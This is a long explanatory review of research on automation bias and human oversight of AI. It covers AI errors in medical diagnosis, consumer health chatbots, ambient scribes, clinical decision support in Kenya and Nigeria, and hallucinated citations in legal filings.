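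In a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI advice lowered their accuracy to well below what they achieved without AI, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*.

Professionals also make errors of omission when using AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included unusually many AI errors.

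There is also some evidence from outside the laboratory. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of software that reads electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a type of irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drug treatment. Clinicians caught most of the errors, but a check that misses a quarter of them would be a poor reason to use software that is often wrong.

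### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Chatbots give doctors a diagnosis and an argument for it, and researchers have started planting errors in these answers to test whether doctors notice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations.

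*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians who saw AI advice with errors planted in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who saw none. The gap was 14 percentage points after adjustment. Those scores cover all six cases, so if the errors didn't affect the other three, the gap on the three cases with errors would be about 28 points.

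The trial shows that doctors can still be misled by wrong advice after a 20-hour course. The course may still have helped, but every participant had taken it, so there were no untrained doctors to compare them with. The trial also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better without ChatGPT.

### Why people miss the errors

The evidence is mixed on whether heavy workloads make people more likely to miss AI errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumor cells made up more than 25% of the cells in tissue samples. They gave their own estimate before they saw the AI's. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, they replaced a correct judgment with the AI's wrong one. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, although it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate.

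The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so it can't be compared directly with the radiologists' results, which look much worse. When the AI was wrong, the experts followed its advice more than 7% of the time. The AI's advice also led the experts to correct a mistake in only 29 assessments, fewer than the number in which it led them to make one.

A long run of correct answers gives people another reason to stop checking. Dratsch and colleagues began by showing participants ten correct suggestions, which may have had this effect. But every participant saw them, so the results don't show how much they mattered.

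Fluent wording may make a chatbot's errors harder to notice, since its wrong answers can read as smoothly as its right ones. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) does cite research on office work in which fluent AI help left people feeling they understood a lot when they had learned the least.

People also check less when they think checking is someone else's job. Skitka found that students who felt the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and students who had relied on the aid may simply have reported that afterwards. But in an office, the clerk may assume the software's makers have tested it properly while the makers assume the clerk will catch its mistakes.

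These mechanisms aren't all specific to AI. Sánchez cites an experiment that gave physicians the same wrong advice but attributed it to either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally in both cases. The main difference between an AI system and a colleague who gives bad advice is that the AI can advise many more people at once.

### When people trust machines too little

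People also sometimes trust a model too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), the psychologists Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had participants choose between relying on a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, and paid them according to how accurate their chosen forecasts were. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the person.

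People can lose confidence in a machine only over errors they notice, so algorithm aversion and automation bias are compatible. Dietvorst and his colleagues showed participants how the forecasts turned out, but a radiologist who accepts a wrong rating usually doesn't find out at the time that it was wrong, and so has no reason to become more careful.

Professionals also sometimes ignore good advice. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found 13 cancers that AI had correctly flagged and the second human reader dismissed. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomized trial with 50 physicians, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve their reasoning. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, according to Sánchez, while GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions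 or asked the model the wrong questions, but the trial didn't test which.

People often say in surveys that they don't trust AI, but this is weak evidence that they will catch its errors. In a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG, only 46% were willing to trust AI. Yet about two-thirds of the employees who used it said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Similarly, the students in Skitka's study thought the aid announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they still followed most of its wrong instructions.

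Many experiments may exaggerate people's tendency to trust AI when it is wrong, known as automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of this bias and four without. Several of the nine gave online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly, tasks they knew nothing about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work similar to their own.

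AI can also improve results overall even if it sometimes misleads people. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with nearly 106,000 women in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two human readers. If the radiologists had been overlooking cancers that the AI missed, more cancers should have surfaced between screenings, but the number did not rise. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, but it is much stronger evidence about one carefully run screening program than any experiment with planted errors.

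### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared results across tasks using standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

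Whether the person or the AI was better made a large difference. Where people were better, the team beat both by 0.46 standard deviations on average. Where AI was better, the team did worse than AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example from a study that used AI of the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
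| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The findings suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. The people judging hotel reviews lacked this skill, and their interventions lowered the AI's score by four points.

As AI gets better at a task, the people reviewing it become less likely to improve its decisions, which is a problem for anyone who sees a human in the loop as a permanent safeguard. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they catch the few errors that would kill someone, because average accuracy counts a fatal mistake the same as a trivial one.

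The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so most tested systems older than today's chatbots. Newer trials show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The doctors using AI still didn't clearly outperform the AI alone.

### Whether reviewers lose their skill

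A reviewer who depends on AI for years might lose the ability to spot its mistakes. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarizes a study of four Polish centers that introduced AI to help find them. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the introduction (795 colonoscopies) to 22.4% in the three months after (648 colonoscopies).

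The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience. But the study was not randomized, and Zhou thinks the patients before and after may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The study also didn't report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. The rate of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, barely changed.

A larger trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and in 27.2% after they stopped, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A smaller loss of skill is still possible, because the results don't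 rule out a fall of up to about 24% in the odds of finding such a polyp. The Polish researchers estimated a 31% fall in the odds of finding an adenoma.

The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that a three-year study at a single center also found no decline. The study's researchers included developers of the AI system, so the Norwegian trial is more convincing. Together, these studies make a large and general loss of skill in colonoscopy look unlikely. They provide little evidence about whether lawyers or programmers lose skill when they let a chatbot do most of their reasoning.

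### What helps people catch errors

Reminding people to be careful does little, as Skitka's "Verify" label showed. Having people reach their own answer before they see the AI's seems more useful. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this reduced overreliance, but it gives up much of the time that AI was supposed to save.

Designers often have AI explain its answers to help people notice mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence ratings made a significant difference on average. A persuasive explanation can even increase trust in a wrong answer. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce overreliance when checking the answer is much easier than doing the task. A radiologist can quickly check a spot the software has circled, but checking a chatbot's argument for a rare disease may take as long as making the diagnosis.

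Telling people afterwards whether the AI was right may matter more. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the studies behind the 106 experiments. Teams tended to do better than either the person or the AI alone when people received explanations and learned the correct answers. They tended to do worse than the better of the two when people received only explanations. The finding is tentative because the studies differed in many other ways. This feedback is hard to give when the correct answer isn't known for years, or ever.

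Warnings about specific answers worked well in one randomized trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with help from ChatGPT-5.1, which gave deliberately wrong advice in three. Half of the physicians also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, plus a traffic light for each answer based on ratings by three other language models. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

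Because physicians saw the test result and the traffic light together, the trial can't separate their effects. The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for other models to detect. If all the models have learned the same mistake, the light will be green and the doctor won't be warned.

### When human oversight becomes an excuse

Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of some AI systems. Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks such requirements can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight they require. He also argued that the policies legitimize bad systems. By promising that a person will make the final decision, an agency can defend software it would otherwise struggle to justify.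 When something goes wrong, that person is blamed instead of the officials who bought the software or the company that built it.

The experiments support the first half of Green's argument fairly well, though not in every setting. People catch many errors, especially in tasks they do better than the machine. The claim about legitimizing bad systems is harder to test, because it requires knowing whether an agency would have rejected the software if it couldn't promise human review. A reviewer who can overrule the machine can also give people a chance to appeal, which matters even if the reviewer misses many errors.

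Green wants agencies to show that using an algorithm is appropriate at all, and to provide evidence that their form of oversight works, before the public and its representatives decide whether to allow the algorithm. He doesn't want agencies to remove the people and leave the software in charge. An agency could gather some of the evidence about oversight by slipping cases with known errors into its reviewers' ordinary workload, before any decision takes effect, and counting how many they catch.

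## Whether chatbots are ready for clinical medicine

Someone at home who asks a chatbot about chest pain has no trained reviewer to catch its mistakes. More than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health information, according to OpenAI figures in ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* (2026). ECRI is a nonprofit that investigates the safety of medical technology. In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records to the chatbot. TechTarget's *More patients use AI chatbots. Is this a patient safety risk?* (2026) reported that Anthropic soon followed with Claude for Healthcare, which has tools for patients and clinicians.

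Clinics also use language models to check clinicians' decisions and write up visits, and Utah has started letting one renew prescriptions. The evidence is much stronger for some of these uses than for others.

### Exam scores and what they leave out

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* that language models now get nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. The models also do well on vignettes, or written descriptions of a patient's case. Some have done well at triage (deciding how urgently a patient needs care). *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* reports that in about 1,500 pediatric emergency cases, ChatGPT 4o chose the same level of urgency as physicians 76% of the time, compared with 53% for nurses. xAI's Grok 3 matched physicians 47% of the time, so one chatbot's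 success is weak evidence that another will do well.

The companies also publish their own tests. OpenAI developed ChatGPT Health alongside HealthBench, a set of health questions that includes emergency triage.

Critics of chatbots' reliability reply that a chatbot can pass a medical exam and still give patients bad advice. An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it, because whoever wrote it knew the answer. But a patient with a terrible headache may not mention a stiff neck because they don't realize it matters.

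### The Oxford study of chatbots and the public

Bean and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, tested this objection on 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common conditions and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that someone in each scenario should consider.

The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+). The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each participant responded to up to two scenarios, and each group gave 600 answers.

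When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants using the same models did so less than 34.5% of the time. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group would have.

The conversations show where the information got lost:

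| Where a relevant condition appeared | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model's answer, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

With GPT-4o, about 29 percentage points were lost because the right condition never came up in the conversation, and at least another 31 because the participant left it out even though it had come up.

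Participants caused much of the first loss by leaving out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information, and participants added more details later in only seven of those 16. The second loss occurred partly because the models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions on participants' final lists, 39% were correct, so participants did only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

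The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words. The chatbot correctly sent one to emergency care but advised the other to lie down in a dark room. An exam that asks each question once can't detect this kind of inconsistency.

The study doesn't show that chatbots make people's medical decisions worse, though it is often cited as proof that they do. Chatbot users were worse than the control group at naming conditions, but they chose the right level of care about as often. Both groups did badly, with only 43% of all answers correct. Even with the full scenario, the models chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time, so better communication alone would not have made them dependable.

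There are good reasons to repeat the study, though they don't show that the problem has gone away. The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and models have improved greatly since then. A newer chatbot might ask better questions and give one clear recommendation. The participants were also imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully, or might panic.

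Bean and colleagues also found that exam questions and simulated patients could not replace tests with real people. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on exam questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. When another language model played the patient, it named relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants did. A company that tests its chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore greatly overestimate how well it works with real people.

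### Did ChatGPT Health miss half of emergencies?

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) is the best-known test of a 2026 product. The researchers wrote 60 vignettes and made 16 versions of each by varying details such as the patient's race, sex and access to care. ChatGPT Health had to choose between monitoring at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, and going to the emergency department. In 51.6% of the emergency cases, it recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours.

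That percentage is much less general than it sounds. It comes from 33 of 64 responses, and the 64 responses cover only two conditions:

- **A severe asthma attack.** ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 28 of 32 responses.
- **Diabetic ketoacidosis,** a dangerous buildup of acid in the blood. It did so in 5 of 32 responses.

In an additional test with cases of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. It seems to have had trouble with patients who were getting worse but did not yet look critically ill. In the asthma case, it identified a warning sign that the patient wasn't breathing out enough carbon dioxide, but played it down because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

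Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, questioned the way the test worked. It forced the chatbot to answer with a letter from A to D and didn't let it ask questions, which is not how people normally use one. They ran the original vignettes, without the 16 variations, through six other leading models in several formats. On the four emergency vignettes, the share of answers that were not urgent enough was:

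| Format | Not urgent enough |
|---|---:|
| Original wording, answer by letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answer by letter | 21% |
| Patient's own style, answer in ordinary prose | 50% |

Every failed prose answer recommended same-day care, even though the prose answers look worst. The graders had to count same-day care as "within 24–48 hours" because the scale had no option between that and going to the emergency department immediately. Many prose answers also told the patient to seek emergency care if a certain symptom appeared, which a single-letter answer can't include.

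So 51.6% isn't a reliable estimate of the share of emergencies that chatbots miss. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health, and their results don't make chatbots look dependable. In an earlier experiment, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the same asthma case 25 times in each of two formats. It recommended emergency care all 25 times when it answered in prose and never when it had to choose a lettered option. If the format of the question can change the answer this much, a company could easily choose a test that its product passes.

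Their criticism also does not address what may be the most worrying result in the original study. ChatGPT Health can show a banner with a suicide hotline when a user seems to be at risk. The banner appeared in all 16 responses about a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none after the researchers added normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the danger. Only four of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts triggered the banner at all, and it appeared more reliably for patients who had no method in mind than for those who did.

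Newer models still miss some urgent cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems. In 50 responses to high-risk questions, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency four times, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight times and Grok 4.1 eleven times. The numbers are small, but even an 8% failure rate would be a serious problem for a service that millions of people consult without a doctor.

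### Invented sentences in medical records

A false statement in a medical record can mislead every clinician who reads it later, whereas a chatbot's false statement usually disappears when the conversation ends. Many hospitals now use ambient scribes, which record a visit and draft the note. In a survey that ECRI (2026) published in August, respondents reported encountering scribes more often than any other AI tool.

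*Careless Whisper* (2024), by Allison Koenecke and colleagues, tested OpenAI's transcription program Whisper and found that about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. Roughly 38% of these inventions were harmful, for example because they described violence. When one speaker talked about a boy who was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added that he had killed people. It invented text more often when speakers paused for longer, as is common in people with aphasia, a language disorder often caused by a stroke.

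If a medical visit contained 20 recordings like those in the study, and each had an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, about 18% of visits would have at least one such error. But Koenecke and colleagues didn't test hospital notes, and AI scribes have changed since then, so the 18% figure is an illustration, not an estimate for current products.

A doctor who reads the draft soon after the visit should notice an invented killing, but an invented dose or allergy is much harder to spot. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that one company whose scribe used a version of Whisper deleted the original audio, so doctors could not check a doubtful sentence against it. Keeping the recording until the doctor has approved the note would be a simple safeguard, although it creates some risk to patients' privacy.

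### What ECRI's ranking is based on

ECRI put the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026, ahead of a sudden loss of access to electronic systems. In its tests, a chatbot wrongly approved placing a surgical electrode over a patient's shoulder blade, where it could cause burns. In March, ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* (2026) put AI in diagnosis first on a separate list of patient safety concerns.

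ECRI's rankings are based on its experts' judgment, not a count of injuries. ECRI tested only general chatbots and left out specialized products such as ChatGPT Health, according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026*. The ranking is a reasonable warning about using general chatbots for medical decisions, but weak evidence that chatbots do more harm than other medical technology.

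No central system in the United States counts how often medical AI gives wrong answers or how often these reach patients. ECRI's August survey had just 124 respondents, mostly people responsible for safety and quality. About 31% said that in the past year they had seen an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading, and 9% said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% weren't sure whether they had seen a wrong output, which suggests that any count based on voluntary reports would miss many errors.

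### The Kenyan clinics

The strongest evidence for chatbots in medicine comes from Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, treat most of its patients. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes for mistakes during the visit. A green light means the tool found no concerns, and a yellow one offers optional advice. A red alert interrupts the officer, who has to read it before continuing but can still reject the advice.

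Michigan Public (2026) spoke to a clinician named Njeri, who had nearly sent a child home when the tool pointed to a heart problem. A specialist confirmed the problem and started treatment. One case doesn't show how often the tool helps, but Penda has also taken part in two large studies.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits with and without the tool, 39,849 in all. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when officers had the tool. That is one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All the researchers worked for Penda, OpenAI or the county government, so an independent test was important.

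*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial at Penda's clinics, run by a team that included some Penda staff. They assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, which occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it.

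After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the result instead favored the AI group, which had 23% lower odds of treatment failure. The adjustment matters because the two groups were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic, for example, accounted for 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's. The adjusted result was not statistically significant, however, and was compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

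The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but a modest one is still quite possible. The researchers' central estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which would be worthwhile for a tool that costs about four cents per patient. Spending on antibiotics also fell by about 15 cents per patient. The researchers found no serious harm from the AI, but the trial was too small to rule out rare harms. They estimated that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

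Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% safe and appropriate, and about 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases, and the experts thought 72% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Since most of the advice was good, the officers must usually have erred by not following it closely enough. Penda's patients might have benefited more if the officers had trusted the AI more, whereas reliability critics usually worry that people trust AI too much.

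### Better notes or better care?

The Kenyan trial also found that officers with AI wrote more complete notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But researchers in Nigeria found that notes can improve without care getting better.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied 660 visits at two clinics in the city of Kano. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then independently examined and treated the patient. Later, the physician compared the health worker's two plans without knowing which was which.

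The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who only read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The AI led health workers to drop some unnecessary malaria tests but add unnecessary ones for anemia and urinary infections, and it didn't help them detect more cases of these conditions.

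The most likely explanation is that the model could react only to what the health worker had written down. If the worker missed a symptom, the model could make the plan fit the note better without making it fit the patient. This can't be the full explanation, though, because the feedback was only somewhat better when the model had the physician's record of the symptoms.

The health workers followed about a third of the recommendations, but they were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. This fits the broader evidence on automation bias, although these workers rejected most of the advice and were poor at choosing which parts to keep.

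These results make the 16% reduction in diagnostic errors at Penda less convincing, because the physicians who counted those errors also worked from notes. The results don't refute that reduction, because the Nigerian tool was a prototype, its users had less medical training, and many of the patients had problems that a health worker would normally refer to a physician, whereas Penda had spent months adjusting its alerts and encouraging its officers to use them. The Nigerian study is also a working paper that hasn't yet been peer reviewed. Still, the results from the two countries together suggest that anyone who wants to show that AI improves care should measure what happens to patients.

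### Who may rely on medical AI

US law exempts some decision-support software from medical device rules if it advises health professionals and lets them independently review the reasons for its recommendations. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interpreted this exemption more generously. Under its 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. Under the new guidance, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the exemption's other conditions.

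The FDA's approach makes sense if professionals can tell good advice from bad. The health workers in Kano could barely do this, though a fully trained specialist might do much better.

The exemption doesn't cover software for patients, but general chatbots mostly avoid the device rules because their makers say they aren't meant to diagnose or treat anyone. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that people use them for triage despite the disclaimers. As a result, the people least able to spot a medical error get advice from products that no regulator has approved for that purpose. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health AI may need safety checks before release, as medical devices do.

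Utah has gone further with a pilot, announced in January 2026, that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for common drugs without a doctor approving each one. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system worked on its own.

Renewing a prescription is much easier than making a diagnosis, because a clinician has already chosen the drug and the patient has already taken it. Delays can also harm patients who run out of medicine. But 250 renewals are too few to show that serious errors are rare. Even if doctors found no errors in the first 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 1,200 errors. The state could have doctors continue to check a random sample, especially for drugs that become dangerous when a patient's kidneys fail or another doctor prescribes something new.

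### Which claims of readiness hold up

Language models have a great deal of medical knowledge. Their best-supported use in actual care is as a second check on a trained clinician, in a clinic that monitors the alerts and adapts them to local guidelines. Agweyu and colleagues' trial is good evidence that this can improve records without causing frequent serious harm, but not yet that it makes patients healthier. AI scribes are probably reasonable for drafting notes if the clinician reads every draft while the visit is fresh in memory, but there is little evidence here on how many errors clinicians miss when they do this.

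Chatbots haven't been shown to be ready to tell patients, without supervision, whether they need urgent care. To be useful, a chatbot would only have to do better than what patients would otherwise do, but in the only large randomized comparison described here, chatbots did no better than an ordinary web search. Repeating that comparison with late-2026 models and patients who have real symptoms would be far more informative than another exam score.

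Hospitals that buy medical AI also need a way to notice when it stops working well, because a company can change the underlying model after the trials end. In November 2026, ECRI said it would work with the FDA to track how AI devices perform in hospitals, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, urged hospitals to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.

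## AI errors in courts, public offices and infrastructure

No central system counts the mistakes of medical AI, but many AI mistakes in law leave a public record, because judges who find an invented case in a filing often say so in a written decision. Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier rulings, so citing one that doesn't exist misstates the law to the court.

### From Mata v. Avianca to 2,334 cases

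The most famous example began as a personal injury claim against the airline Avianca. The plaintiff's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyers stood by the cases when the court questioned them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm.

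Castel attached one of the fake opinions to his ruling as an example. The two main legal research services, Westlaw and Lexis, then added its text to their databases, with links to more fake cases, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). Both services removed it within a few days.

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, has since built a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It had 2,334 cases from around the world by late November 2026, as Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reported. Most are American. Langham (2026) gives the US total for each year, and Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the entries that involve lawyers:

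| Year | All US cases (counted in July 2026) | US cases involving lawyers (counted in October 2026) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2023 | 11 | 4 |
| 2024 | 37 | 14 |
| 2025 | 524 | 207 |
| 2026 so far | 668 | 361 |

People representing themselves accounted for 59% of the US cases in October 2026, and lawyers for 39%. The split was almost exactly the same a year earlier, when there were 324 US cases, based on numbers reported by Cronkite News (2025). Cases involving lawyers have therefore grown about as fast as the rest, even though lawyers have legal training and can lose their licenses.

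Penalties are usually modest. Of the 587 US entries that involve lawyers, 158 list a sum of money, and the median is $3,000. The largest sum, $110,204, came from a case in Oregon. Some of these sums include the other side's legal fees. About one in five entries mentions a professional sanction, and some mention only a warning.

### Is the rate rising, or only the number?

Nobody can calculate an error rate from the database, because nobody knows how many filings AI helped to write. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from a company that sells software to law firms, compares about 955 documented US cases with roughly 40 million court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 42,000. But most of those 40 million cases probably never involved a brief written with AI, and the 955 include only cases in which somebody noticed the errors.

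The count could have risen because more people use AI to write filings, because each AI-written filing contains more errors, or because courts have become better at spotting them. There is good evidence that more people are going to court without a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, examined about 2.8 million federal civil filings and found that the share from self-represented plaintiffs rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% after it. The number of their filings rose by 55%. In civil rights cases and one other large category, he estimated that 13.9% of the complaints they wrote without a court's template showed signs of AI drafting beyond what his method found in older complaints. The study can't prove that AI caused the increase in filings. Even if it did, a 55% increase can't explain the fourteenfold growth in US hallucination cases between 2024 and 2025. Heavier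 use of AI within filings and closer checking by courts could explain much more of it.

The evidence on errors per filing is mixed. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave eight versions of ChatGPT the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share of fake citations fell from around 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. If the errors are independent, a brief with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one fake at GPT-4o's rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's. The newer models also cited more cases per document, and the cases were more obscure than GPT-3.5's, so they take longer to check.

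Models released since then may be better. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by *Nature*, of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, in which the newest almost never invented academic sources. The analysis isn't peer reviewed and didn't cover legal citations, but it fits the recent fall in cases in Charlotin's database, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools.

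Part of this fall may not be real, because some cases take months to reach the database. On October 10 it had 2,184 cases in total. By November 23 it had 2,217 from before October alone, so at least 33 older cases were added in those six weeks. The third-quarter figure will probably rise further, but the rapid growth of 2025 has clearly stopped.

Researchers who scanned 2.47 million biomedical papers found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 and 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. Courts could estimate the rate of fabricated citations in filings by checking every citation in a random sample each year.

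Software could do some of that checking, but it isn't yet good enough to do it alone. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents look for them. The best agent, which used GPT-5, found 84% of the errors, but judging by its overall score, roughly six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in the test contained an error. Errors are rarer in ordinary briefs, so an even larger share of the warnings would be false there.

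### Tools made for lawyers

Companies that sell AI to lawyers have claimed that their products avoid this problem. The products search real legal documents before answering, so they rely less on the model's memory. To check claims such as "hallucination-free", Stanford researchers tested several of these products, including tools from Lexis and Westlaw. Their 2025 article reported hallucination rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library.

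These rates include answers that cited a real case for something it doesn't say, so they don't mean that up to a third of the cases were invented. Liu and colleagues left such answers out of their comparison of ChatGPT versions, so the two sets of figures can't show whether legal tools are better or worse than ChatGPT.

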